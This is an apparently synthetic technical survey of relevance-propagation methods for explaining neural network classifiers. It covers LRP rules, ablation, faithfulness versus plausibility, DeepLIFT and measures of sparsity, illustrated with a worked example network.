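# Sparsity and faithfulness of relevance-propagation explanations for neural network classifiers

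## Hidden units, classifier decisions and what an explanation must show

Relevance propagation is a family of methods for explaining the decisions of neural networks. These methods take the score a network gives one class and pass it backward, layer by layer, dividing it among the units that produced it. Each unit and input feature ends up with a signed share of the score, called its relevance. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method to show which pixels an image classifier's decision rested on, usually as a heatmap over the image.

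The backward pass also assigns a relevance score to every unit inside the network. The few units with the highest scores are sometimes responsible for the decision, but checking this requires two measurements. Sparsity measures how few units account for most of the relevance, and faithfulness measures whether the output depends on those units.

### From an input to a logit

A classifier takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns one number per class. A neural network computes these numbers through layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation, which goes on to the next layer. Training sets the weights and biases. A very common nonlinear function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive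 numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

A hidden unit is any unit between the input and the output. In a convolutional network, a standard design for images, one small filter slides over the whole image, and its activations at all positions form a channel. In these networks, a hidden unit means one channel. A silent unit is one whose activation is zero on the given input. Many papers call this a "dead neuron", which is slightly misleading because the same unit may be active on another image.

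The last layer applies no ReLU and outputs one raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Relevance propagation normally starts from the logit of the predicted class.

An explanation of a single logit shows why that score is high, which need not be why the class won. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function of the input to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. For example, if a classifier has two classes with logits 7 and 4, the first has a probability of about 95%. Adding ten times some input feature to both logits keeps the classifier's predictions and confidence the same on every input, but makes each logit depend heavily on that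 feature. Explaining the difference between the two logits avoids this problem, because the added function cancels.

### An example network

A network small enough to work through by hand has two inputs, three hidden units in its first layer, two in its second, and no biases. On the input x1 = 2, x2 = 1 it computes:

- a1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) = 3
- a2 = ReLU(x1 − x2) = 1
- a3 = ReLU(x2 − x1) = 0
- b1 = ReLU(2·a1 − a2) = 5
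- b2 = ReLU(a1 + a2 + a3) = 4
- logit = b1 + 0.5·b2 = 7

Unit a3 is silent on this input. Unit a2 pulls in two directions, since it lowers b1 and raises b2.

### Attributing the logit to a unit

Attributing the logit to a unit means stating how much of its value came from that unit. This is easy for a purely linear model because the score is a sum of weights times inputs, with one term for each feature. In *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016) explain the intuition that a feature should count as relevant only if it is present and the classifier reacts to it. The product of weight and input meets both conditions.

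The weight alone measures how sensitive the output is to an input, while relevance is meant to measure how much the input contributed. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with an investor whose capital in ten years will be 1.05 times the first investment plus 10 times the second. An extra dollar would add more to the final capital if it went into the second investment, which has the larger multiplier. But if the investor put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final capital and the second for $10,000. The first investment therefore contributes more, even though the final capital is more sensitive to the second.

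Gradient times activation extends the linear answer to hidden units by multiplying each unit's activation by the gradient of the logit with respect to that unit. This gradient is the rate at which the logit changes when the unit's activation changes slightly and the later layers respond. In the example, a1 affects the logit through b1, at a rate of 2 × 1 = 2, and through b2, at a rate of 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. Its gradient is therefore 2.5 and its score is 2.5 × 3 = 7.5. For a2, the two routes give a gradient of −1 + 0.5 = −0.5, and the score is also −0.5. Unit a3 scores zero because its activation is zero. These three scores add up to 7, as do the scores of the second layer (5 and 2) and of the inputs (4 and 3). Ancona and colleagues proved that in networks whose only nonlinearity is ReLU, one of the basic propagation rules yields exactly these input scores. Other rules divide the relevance differently.

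The method takes little compute, but its scores can be badly wrong. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) describes two failures, saturation and overshoot. In saturation, the output rises with a unit's activation up to some level and is flat beyond it. The gradient on the flat part is zero, so the unit gets a score of zero even if the output depends entirely on it. In overshoot, a unit's score exceeds the output. For example, if the output is ReLU(y − 1) and y = 1.1, the output is 0.1 but the gradient is 1, so y gets a score of 1.1, eleven times the output.

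### Ablation

Ablation is a more direct check. It replaces the unit's activation with a fixed value, usually zero or the unit's average over a data set, then reruns the rest of the network to measure how much the logit changes.

For most units in the example, setting the activation to zero changes the logit by the amount that gradient times activation predicts. The exception is a1. With a1 at zero, b1 would fall to −1, but ReLU stops it at 0, so the logit drops by 6.5 instead of the predicted 7.5. Setting a1 and a2 to zero together lowers the logit by 7, to 0, while their separate drops add up to only 6. One score per feature cannot represent such interactions, so no choice of scores fully avoids this problem. Ancona and colleagues showed that the attribution methods they studied match the effect of removing every possible group of features only when the model behaves linearly.

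We need more inputs to compute averages, so suppose the data set contains only one other input, x1 = 1 and x2 = 2, for which a1 = 3, a2 = 0, a3 = 1, b1 = 6, b2 = 4 and the logit is 8. The table gives the results for the original input, with increases shown as negative drops.

| Unit | Activation | Gradient times activation | Drop in logit, unit set to zero | Drop in logit, unit set to its average |
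|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 3 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 0 |
| a2 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| a3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| b1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | −0.5 |
| b2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Unit a1 is the most important under zero ablation but has no effect under average ablation, because its activation is the same on both inputs. Zero ablation compares a unit's activation with the unit's absence, whereas average ablation compares it with the unit's usual level. The silent unit a3 matters only under average ablation. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues, 2021) proves that a silent unit contributes nothing in any combination with the other units of its layer, but the proof treats zero activation as absence.

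In real networks, the choice of replacement value can affect the result more than the unit's importance does. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) separates two ways in which a replacement does damage. The replacement deletes information about the input, and it may also insert false information ("spoofing"), so that later layers respond as if to a different input or to a combination that never occurred in training. Only the damage from deletion reflects the unit's importance. To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson searched for the constant that does the least damage and tested it on GPT-2-small, an early language model, in a task where the model must work out which of two people received something. For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% of the damage that zero did and 33.0% of the damage that the average did, so most of the damage measured by zero ablation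 came from the choice of zero.

*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that zeroing units in convolutional image classifiers did significantly less damage than replacing their activations with averages. A plausible reason is that zero is an ordinary value for a ReLU unit, which outputs zero whenever its feature is missing. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), by contrast, describes zero as an arbitrary value for the components of a language model. A result deserves less trust if it holds under only one replacement value. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that both zero and average ablation can push activations outside their normal range, but its main comparison, between units attributed to a task's own domain and units attributed to other domains, came out the same way under three kinds of ablation.

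### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, set out the distinction the field now uses between plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that led to the model's output. They illustrate the danger of a plausible but unfaithful explanation with a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive explanation that has little to do with how the model reached the prediction.

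In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) applied relevance propagation to two image classifiers that both recognised horses well. The deep neural network's relevance lay on the horse and rider. The other classifier, an older kind of model built on Fisher vectors, had its relevance in the lower left corner, on a source tag that appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures. Removing the tag weakened the Fisher vector model's output but left the neural network's virtually unchanged. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector model's classification from "car" to "horse". A heatmap covering the horse would have pleased more viewers of the Fisher vector model, but it would have been wrong about what the model relied on.

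Asking people whether an explanation looks right therefore does not test its faithfulness, and neither does showing that users do better with the explanation than without it. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with these highlights, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

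The remaining way to test an explanation is to intervene on the input or the network and observe the output. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, notes that such tests are proxies, each with its own assumptions, because nobody can observe the decision process directly. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that any two of three established criteria can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. Calling an explanation faithful therefore means little without saying which test was used. Faithfulness is also a matter of degree, since any explanation shorter than the network itself leaves something out.

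### Why sparsity is wanted

A complete list of relevance scores for a large network may contain thousands or millions of numbers, too many for anyone to read. A short list is readable and also gives a researcher something to test or modify. There is evidence that short lists sometimes exist. Dhamdhere and colleagues ranked the 5,484 filters of an ImageNet classifier by a refinement of gradient times activation, which adds up gradients as the input changes from a blank image to the real one. Over 100 images, they had to ablate only 3.7 of the top filters on average to change the predicted class. In a network that judges the sentiment of reviews, however, a relatively large number of filters were influential on every input, so sparsity depends on the network as well as on the method. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about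 100 hidden units are enough to control a language model's behaviour on a standard test of whether verbs agree with their subjects.

A sparse explanation can still be wrong. In the example network, "the decision came from a3" is as short as an explanation can be, but a3 was silent. Requiring the chosen units to reproduce the original output does not rule out this error. Khakzar and colleagues wrote a pruning procedure that pursues this goal but never removes a silent unit, and ran it on an image classifier with 1,000 images. When it kept a tenth of the units, about 69% of those had been silent in the original network. They became active only because removing other units changed their inputs. The same can happen in the example network, where setting x1 to 0 gives a3 an activation of 1. The procedure was designed to fail in this way, so the 69% is not an estimate of how ordinary pruning performs,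 but it shows that a small subnetwork with the right output can consist largely of units that had no part in the decision.

### One input or many

So far "the decision" has meant one output on one input, and an explanation of it is a per-input explanation. An across-input explanation is a single ranking or subnetwork meant to hold for a class or a whole data set. Lapuschkin and colleagues show that averaging per-input explanations may hide differences between inputs. In one picture of a ship the relevance falls on the wheelhouse, in another on the sails or the bow. Averaged over all ships, it forms a blob in the centre of the image and no longer shows which part mattered in any one picture.

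Hidden units raise the same difficulty. In the example, a1 is active on both inputs, a2 only on the original input, and a3 only on x1 = 1, x2 = 2. Each decision therefore involves two first-layer units, and the two decisions together involve three. Only a1 scores high on both inputs, at 7.5 each time, but its activation is the same on both, so it cannot explain why the two logits differ.

Even for the single input, the short answer is not fully reliable. The top-scoring units in their layers are a1 and b1. Keeping those two and setting the other three to zero gives a logit of 6, close to the original 7. But b1's activation rises from 5 to 6 because a2 no longer reduces it, so the logits are close partly because of a computation that the full network never performed. This raises the question of when a small set of high-relevance units accurately explains a decision.

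## How relevance is passed back to hidden units

A unit's relevance depends on the propagation rule as well as on the network and the input. In the example network, the choice of rule determines whether a2 counts for or against the decision. Bach and colleagues proposed several rules when they introduced the method as layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), and other researchers have since added more.

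### The backward pass

LRP first runs the network as usual to compute every activation. It then sets the output unit's relevance to the logit being explained. Samek, Arras and colleagues suggest in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* that, when the prediction is wrong, starting from the correct class may be better than starting from the predicted one. In *Not Just A Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) subtract the average of a unit's weights to the logits from each of those weights, so that a unit that raises every logit equally scores zero.

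The logit's relevance passes first to the units that feed into it. Each unit contributes its activation times the weight of its connection, and the basic rule gives it a share of the relevance equal to its share of the sum. In the example, b1 contributed 5 to the logit of 7 and b2 contributed 0.5 × 4 = 2, so their relevance scores are 5 and 2.

The same step then applies to b1 and b2. The sum inside b1 was 5, made up of 6 from a1 and −1 from a2. Unit a1 therefore gets 6/5 of b1's relevance of 5, which is 6, and a2 gets −1/5, which is −1. The sum inside b2 was 4, with 3 from a1, 1 from a2 and nothing from a3, so b2's relevance of 2 splits into 1.5, 0.5 and 0. Adding each unit's shares gives 7.5 for a1, −0.5 for a2 and 0 for a3.

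One more step passes the relevance back to the inputs. In the sum inside a1, x1 contributed 2 and x2 contributed 1, so a1's relevance of 7.5 splits into 5 for x1 and 2.5 for x2. In the sum inside a2, x1 contributed 2 and x2 contributed −1, so a2's relevance of −0.5 splits into −1 for x1 and +0.5 for x2. The share of x2 is positive because x2 lowered a unit that counted against the decision. In total, x1 has a relevance of 4 and x2 has a relevance of 3.

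A heatmap shows only the scores at the input layer. To explain the decision in terms of hidden units, one can stop at any hidden layer and use the scores there. In a convolutional network, a channel's relevance is the sum of the relevance at all its positions. Propagating relevance through the whole network takes about as long as one backward pass during training, and Samek and colleagues report that fast implementations can compute hundreds of explanations per second.

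### Conservation and where it fails

In the example, relevance adds up to 7 in every layer. Bach and colleagues made this conservation of relevance the defining requirement of LRP. It holds if every unit passes down exactly as much relevance as it has. Conservation lets us read the scores as shares of the logit, so a1 accounts for about 107% of it and a2 for −7%.

Conservation alone guarantees very little. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) point out in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* that a method could assign the whole score to the first pixel of every image and still conserve it. Bach and colleagues give a less obvious example, in which each input gets relevance in proportion to the absolute size of its contribution. The relevances add up to the score, but when the score is positive, every input appears to support the decision, including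 inputs that lowered the score.

Biases break conservation because a bias is part of a unit's sum but is not itself a unit. Under the basic rule, the units below a unit with relevance R share a total of R × (1 − bias/sum), where the sum includes the bias. If b1 had a bias of 1, its activation would be 6 and the logit would be 8, but the scores of a1, a2 and a3 would still total 7, because the bias would absorb the remaining 1. With a bias of −1, the logit would be 6, but the scores would still total 7. Bach and colleagues suggest spreading the bias's share over the units below if exact conservation matters.

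The stabilising term also breaks conservation, in this case by design. The basic rule divides each contribution to a unit by the sum of the contributions, so the fractions become very large when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. Contributions of 10 and −9.9, for example, sum to 0.1 and give fractions of 100 and −99. The epsilon rule adds a small constant, ε, to the size of the sum before dividing. In a network without biases, a unit then passes on only |sum|/(|sum| + ε) of its relevance. With ε = 1, a unit whose sum is 0.1 passes on 9% and one whose sum is 10 passes on 91%. The rule therefore removes relevance mainly from units whose contributions were small or nearly cancelled.

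### Four rules and their treatment of negative contributions

The rules are easiest to compare for a single connection. Let c be the lower unit's contribution to the upper unit, and let C be the sum of all contributions to the upper unit, plus its bias. Let c⁺ = max(c, 0) and c⁻ = min(c, 0), and let C⁺ and C⁻ be the sums of the positive and negative contributions. If activations are never negative, each rule gives the lower unit the following fraction of the upper unit's relevance.

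| Rule | Fraction | Effect on negative contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | c / C | Keeps them at full size |
| Epsilon | c / (C + ε), or c / (C − ε) if C is negative | Shrinks them together with the positive ones |
| Gamma | (c + γc⁺) / (C + γC⁺) | Shrinks them relative to the positive ones |
| Alpha-beta, with α − β = 1 | α·c⁺/C⁺ − β·c⁻/C⁻ | Gives them a total weight of β, and drops them if β = 0 |

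The gamma rule comes from *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* by Montavon, Binder and colleagues, and the other three rules come from Bach and colleagues. As γ grows, the gamma rule approaches the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0. This setting, called the positive-only rule, passes relevance only along positive contributions. All four rules are for the fully connected and convolutional layers of ReLU networks. The attention and normalisation layers of language models need other rules.

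The next table shows the result of applying each rule to the example, from the logit down to the first hidden layer. The values of ε and γ are larger than usual to make their effects visible. The last row repeats the zero-ablation results.

| Rule | a1 | a2 | a3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 7.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 7 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 5.43 | −0.38 | 0 | 5.05 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 6.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 7 |
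| Alpha-beta, α = 1, β = 0 | 6.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 7 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 11.5 | −4.5 | 0 | 7 |
| Drop in logit, unit set to zero | 6.5 | −0.5 | 0 | – |

The row for α = 2 assumes that a unit without negative inputs distributes its relevance using the basic rule. Otherwise, the formula would double that unit's relevance, and relevance would not be conserved.

The rules give a2 different scores because they treat its effect on b1 differently. Unit a2 lowered b1 by 1 and raised b2 by 1, and b1 has twice the weight of b2 in the logit, so on balance a2 worked against the decision. The positive-only rule counts only a2's support for b2, which gives a score of +0.5. Under the gamma rule, a2's score moves between these two results as γ changes, crossing zero at γ = 5/6.

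The basic rule matches zero ablation for a2 but, like gradient times activation, overstates a1. The positive-only rule matches zero ablation exactly for a1 but gives a2 the wrong sign. Its match for a1 is partly luck, since a1 is the only unit that supports b1.

The rules also affect how concentrated the relevance looks. Montavon and colleagues found that heatmaps made with α = 2 and β = 1 worked well for one ImageNet classifier, CaffeNet, but tended to be too sparse for another, GoogLeNet. A short list of relevant units may therefore result from the rule as much as from the network. Some later variants of LRP prune the backward pass to make the list shorter.

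### Why the basic rule equals gradient times activation

In a ReLU network without biases, the basic rule gives each unit a score equal to its gradient times its activation. The proof proceeds one layer at a time, backward from the output.

Suppose that each unit in a layer has relevance A × g, where A is its activation and g is the gradient of the logit with respect to A. This is true of the output unit, whose activation is the logit and whose gradient is 1. A unit in the layer below has activation a and is connected to an upper unit by a weight w. Without biases, the sum inside an active ReLU unit equals its activation, so the basic rule passes down (a × w / A) × A × g, which simplifies to a × w × g. Adding this up over all the upper units gives a times the sum of w × g, and that sum is the lower unit's gradient by the chain rule. Inactive upper units add nothing to the relevance or the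 gradient, since their relevance is zero and a ReLU's gradient is zero when it is off. Relevance in the lower layer is therefore also activation times gradient, and the argument repeats down to the inputs.

Shrikumar and colleagues published this argument in 2016. The argument also applies to networks with biases, as long as the rule includes the bias in the sum it divides by. The scores then still equal gradient times activation, but they no longer add up to the logit.

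LRP also works for functions that have no derivatives, so Bach and colleagues presented it as more general than derivative-based methods. In an ordinary ReLU classifier, however, the basic rule has no advantage over gradient times activation and shares its failures, including saturation and overshoot. Any advantage LRP has there must come from its other rules.

### Different rules at different depths

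Early applications used one rule throughout the network. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, describe what goes wrong with this. Under the basic rule, heatmaps for deep networks become complicated and noisy. The cause is gradient shattering: in a deep ReLU network the gradient changes erratically between similar inputs, even where the output itself is stable, and the basic rule inherits this. The alpha-beta rule gives much cleaner heatmaps but hardly distinguishes between classes. In a picture containing a tiger cat and a Bernese mountain dog, it highlighted nearly the same regions for both. (Positive-only rules can also be insensitive to the trained weights of later layers, which is a more serious problem.)

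Practitioners have therefore settled on a composite:

- the epsilon or basic rule in the fully connected layers near the output, where positive and negative evidence separates the classes;
- the alpha-beta rule, usually with α = 1 or 2, in the convolutional layers;
- often a "flat" rule at the input, which divides relevance equally among all inputs of a unit.

Kohlbrenner and colleagues noted that researchers had adopted this practice because the heatmaps looked better, and they measured the difference. They scored each heatmap by the fraction of positive relevance that fell inside the human-annotated box around the object. They did this for one network on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and for another on roughly 10,000 Pascal VOC images. The score makes sense only if the networks rely on the object rather than the background, so they first checked this by covering one or the other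 with average colours. Covering the object lowered the logit more, especially when the object was small. The composite located objects better than the uniform rules did and distinguished better between classes.

This is good evidence about where in the image the relevance should go, but only indirect evidence about hidden units. A rule could place its relevance inside the box and still rank the units in some layer wrongly. The composite also changes less for hidden units than for heatmaps, because the scores in a layer depend only on the rules used above it. The flat rule at the input does not affect them. The last convolutional layer lies directly below the fully connected layers, so its channels get their relevance from the epsilon or basic rule alone, and their scores are close to or equal to gradient times activation.

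### Deep Taylor decomposition

Bach and colleagues chose their rules largely by judgement. Montavon and colleagues looked for a principle behind them in the Taylor expansion, which approximates a function by its value at a chosen point plus its slope there times the distance from that point. If the chosen point is a root, an input where the output is zero, the approximation divides the entire output among the features, with one slope-times-distance term for each. For a picture that the network classifies as "building", a good root would be the same picture with only the building blurred out.

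Finding a root for a whole network takes a lot of computation, and the network's gradients are noisy, so deep Taylor decomposition makes a separate Taylor expansion for each unit. It assumes that a unit's relevance is its activation times a constant, so while the unit is active, its relevance is a linear function of the activations in the layer below. A root is any set of lower-layer activations at which the unit's activation just reaches zero. Each lower unit's share of the relevance is the difference between its activation and its value at the root, multiplied by the weight connecting it to the unit above and by the constant.

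Every unit has many roots, and each propagation rule corresponds to one way of choosing among them. For b1, which is defined as 2·a1 − a2 and equals 5 on the original input, the constant is 1.

- Shrinking a1 and a2 in proportion switches b1 off only when both reach zero. Unit a1 moves by 3 at a weight of 2, which gives 6, and a2 moves by 1 at a weight of −1, which gives −1. This is the basic rule.
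- Shrinking a1 alone switches b1 off at a1 = 0.5. Unit a1 moves by 2.5, which gives 5, and a2 does not move, so it gets nothing. This is the positive-only rule.
- The gamma rule shrinks both units, but a1 proportionally more.

The rules disagree about a2 because they compare b1 with different states. The basic rule uses a state in which both lower units are off. The positive-only rule uses a state in which a2 still lowers b1 by the full amount, so a2 cannot account for any of the difference in b1.

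Montavon and colleagues favoured the positive-only rule for hidden layers because it conserves relevance and never produces negative relevance from a positive score. They acknowledged that ruling out negative relevance amounts to assuming that the network contains no contradictory evidence. Unit a2 violates this assumption, and units with mixed effects are presumably common in real networks. Their proofs cover networks with one hidden layer and no positive biases. For deeper networks, they also need the constant to change very little when the lower activations change, which they argued for but did not prove.

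In *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Sixt and Landgraf (2022) argue that the theory violates its own conditions. A ReLU network is linear within small regions of its input space, and the expansion is exact only if the root lies in the same region as the input. Sixt and Landgraf prove that working layer by layer does not enlarge the permitted region. They also tested four rules on a small random network with 1,000 inputs, and every rule placed some of its roots outside the region. This result is enough to refute a general guarantee, but because the network was untrained, it does not show how badly the theory fails for trained networks.

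Their other objection applies even when the roots are in the right place. If the roots stay fixed under small changes of the input, deep Taylor decomposition reduces to the gradient times the distance from the root. When the root is zero, this is gradient times input, a method that already existed. If the roots move with the input, their movement can be chosen to produce any explanation, so the theory doesn't constrain the result.

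Deep Taylor decomposition still helps show which comparison a rule makes, but it does not establish which comparison is right. Sixt and Landgraf quote the later overview by Montavon and colleagues, which advises readers to inspect the network's layers and "ask the human what kind of explanation is most understandable". That is a criterion of plausibility, so a rule chosen this way still needs a separate test of faithfulness.

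### DeepLIFT and the choice of a reference

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) presents DeepLIFT, which explicitly compares the input with a reference input chosen by the user, such as an entirely black image for a task of recognising white digits on black. The network runs on both inputs, and DeepLIFT explains the difference between the two outputs by the differences between the activations. The contributions in each layer must add up to the difference in output, a requirement that replaces conservation.

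To compute the contributions, DeepLIFT assigns each step of the network a multiplier, the change in output per unit of change in input. For a weighted sum, the multiplier is the weight. For a ReLU, the main rule (Rescale) divides the change in the ReLU's output by the change in its input. DeepLIFT combines multipliers as the chain rule combines derivatives, multiplying them along each route and adding the results across routes. Multipliers describe the whole change from the reference to the input, while a gradient describes only an infinitely small one.

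This helps with both overshoot and saturation. For the output ReLU(y − 1) at y = 1.1, DeepLIFT with a reference of zero gives y a score of 0.1, which equals the output, whereas gradient times activation gives 1.1. For saturation, suppose an output rises with i1 + i2 until the sum reaches 1, then stays flat. At i1 = i2 = 1, setting either input to zero leaves the output unchanged, so ablating one input at a time gives both a score of zero, as gradients do. DeepLIFT gives each input half of the output.

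In the example network, a reference of zero makes all reference activations zero, and DeepLIFT gives the same scores as the basic rule. The scores change if the reference is the other input in the data set, x1 = 1 and x2 = 2, where the logit is 8. DeepLIFT then divides a difference of −1 among the hidden units. It gives a1 a score of 0, since its activation is 3 on both inputs, and gives a2 and a3 −0.5 each. Unit a3 is inactive on the original input, but it was active on the reference and raised b2, so its inactivity is part of the reason the logit is lower. None of the four LRP rules can give an inactive unit any relevance, because they all divide relevance in proportion to contributions and an inactive unit contributes nothing.

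Shrikumar and colleagues tested an early version of DeepLIFT on a network that detects whether a DNA sequence contains both of two short patterns. On a correctly classified sequence, DeepLIFT gave high scores to both patterns, while gradient times input missed one. The Rescale rule can also fail. For example, if a network computes the smaller of two inputs with a reference of zero, the rule gives all the credit to the smaller input, although both determine the result. To handle such cases, the 2017 paper adds the RevealCancel rule, which treats positive and negative differences separately.

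DeepLIFT also depends heavily on the reference. Its designers say that choosing well requires knowledge of the problem and may involve several references. For DNA, they used either the average frequencies of the four bases or many shuffled copies of the sequence. DeepLIFT users therefore have to decide what to compare the decision with, while LRP leaves that comparison implicit in the rule.

### Concept relevance propagation

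A relevance score measures how much a hidden unit mattered to a decision, but not what the unit responds to. A heatmap combines the effects of all hidden units into one picture, so it does not show each unit's effect separately. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) addresses both limitations.

Their method runs the backward pass down to a chosen layer, sets the relevance of all but the selected units there to zero, and continues to the input. The resulting heatmap shows those units' part in the decision. In the example, under the basic rule, keeping only b1 gives 2 for x1 and 3 for x2, and keeping only b2 gives 2 for x1 and 0 for x2. The ordinary heatmap, with 4 for x1 and 3 for x2, is the sum of the two. It does not show that x2 affects the logit only through b1, since the effects of x2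 on b2 through a1 and a2 cancel out.

To find out what a unit responds to, researchers commonly collect the inputs on which it is most active. Achtibat and colleagues instead collect the inputs on which it is most relevant, because a unit can be highly active on an image without the network making much use of that unit. Relevance is also specific to an output, so the same unit can have different example images for different classes. The method then crops each example to the part that the unit's own heatmap highlights.

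In one example, a network classified a photograph of a northern flicker, a spotted woodpecker. The ordinary heatmap highlighted the head, as it did for almost every bird examined. The relevance scores of the hidden channels revealed details that the heatmap did not show. The most relevant feature was the dotted texture of the plumage, found mainly on the bird's body. Channels for a red spot and for black eyes accounted for the relevance on the head, and the red-spot channel also responded to a strip of red in the tail feathers.

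The backward pass can also start from a hidden unit to show which units in lower layers it depends on. For an image of a bee-eater, one channel that seemed to detect an animal on a branch got its relevance from lower channels for horizontal wood and for colourful feathers. The resulting graph is close to a path through the network, though here it shows only the two strongest sources at each step.

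Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that the names of these features are the researchers' own interpretations of the example images. As before, the scores depend on the propagation rule. In the example, the basic rule produces a heatmap for a2 with −1 for x1 and +0.5 for x2. The positive-only rule produces +0.5 for x1 and 0 for x2, and someone who saw only that heatmap would conclude that a2 supported the decision.

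## Measuring sparsity on a single input

The first hidden layer of the example network has only three units, so we can see without a formula that a1 has most of the relevance. For a layer with hundreds of units, researchers summarise how concentrated the scores are in a single number. They use several measures for this, which can give conflicting results for the same explanation.

### Four measures of concentration

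All four measures are computed from each unit's share of the total absolute relevance in its layer, s = |r| / Σ|r|, where r is the unit's relevance. Under the basic rule, a1, a2 and a3 have relevance scores of 7.5, −0.5 and 0. Their absolute values add up to 8, so the shares are 94%, 6% and 0%.

| Measure | Formula | Value in the example | Range for N units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage count | Fewest units whose shares add up to a stated level | 1 for 90%, 2 for 95% | 1 to N |
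| Gini index | 1 − 2 × Σ s₍ₖ₎ × (N − k + ½) / N, with shares in ascending order | 0.625 | 0 to 1 − 1/N |
| Entropy | −Σ s × ln(s) | 0.23 | 0 to ln(N) |
| Participation number | 1 / Σ s² | 1.13 | 1 to N |

A sparser explanation has a higher Gini index but a lower value on the other three measures.

The Gini index comes from economics, where it measures wealth inequality. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (Chalasani, Chen and colleagues, 2018) applied it to the scores of input features. In the example, the formula multiplies the shares 0, 0.0625 and 0.9375 by 2.5/3, 1.5/3 and 0.5/3. The products add up to 0.1875, so the index is 1 − 2 × 0.1875 = 0.625. If a1 had all the relevance, the index would be 0.667, the maximum for three units.

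*Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) defines the complexity of an explanation as the entropy of its shares. Entropy is hard to interpret directly, but its exponential is an effective number of units, here e^0.23 = 1.26. *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings* (2025) uses this conversion to count the cues behind a prediction.

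The participation number is also an effective number of units. It equals the squared sum of absolute relevance divided by the sum of squares, here 8² / (7.5² + 0.5²) = 64/56.5 = 1.13. If k units had equal relevance and the rest had none, it would be exactly k. Some papers, including *A Class of Rényi-based Concentration Metrics for Kolmogorov–Arnold Geometry in Multilayer Perceptrons* (Fernández, Jiménez-Cordero and Paris, 2026), instead report its square root, here 1.06, and call it the "participation ratio".

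The same paper uses the Rényi entropies, a family that connects these measures. Higher orders give more weight to the largest shares. Order 0 counts every unit with a nonzero score, order 1 is the ordinary entropy, order 2 is the logarithm of the participation number, and infinite order depends only on the largest share. For the example, the effective numbers of units at these orders are 2, 1.26, 1.13 and 1.07.

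The differences are small here but can be large when many units have small scores. Suppose one unit holds half the relevance and 1,000 others share the rest equally. The participation number is 4, the effective number from entropy is 63, and covering 90% of the relevance takes 801 units. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), which applies the first two formulas to a different kind of data, also notes that entropy is more sensitive to a heavy tail. A participation number of 4 therefore doesn't mean that the top four units explain the decision. The coverage count is the most informative of the four measures for someone who intends to read a list of units, provided the coverage level is stated.

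### What the measures ignore

None of the measures depends on which units have the relevance. If a rule wrongly gave a1's score of 7.5 to the silent unit a3, all four values would stay the same. The measures also ignore sign, so a2 would count the same if it supported the decision. Reporting positive and negative relevance separately preserves this distinction.

The score also depends on how a paper removes the sign. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) squares each unit's contribution before computing the entropy, then divides the entropy by its maximum, ln(N), which gives a scale from 0 to 1. Squaring makes the small share of a2 almost vanish, so the example scores 0.03, whereas it would score 0.21 with absolute values.

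Sparsity measures differ in how layer width affects them. *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008) compares fifteen measures against six criteria, and only the Gini index meets all of them. Two of the criteria are that adding zeros should increase sparsity and that duplicating every entry should leave it unchanged.

These criteria suit a measure of inequality, but not necessarily a measure of how many units a reader has to examine. Adding 97 units with zero relevance to the example layer would raise the Gini index from 0.625 to 0.99, although the same two units would still have all the relevance. The participation number would stay at 1.13. Duplicating every unit would double both the number of units a reader has to examine and the participation number, but the Gini index would not change.

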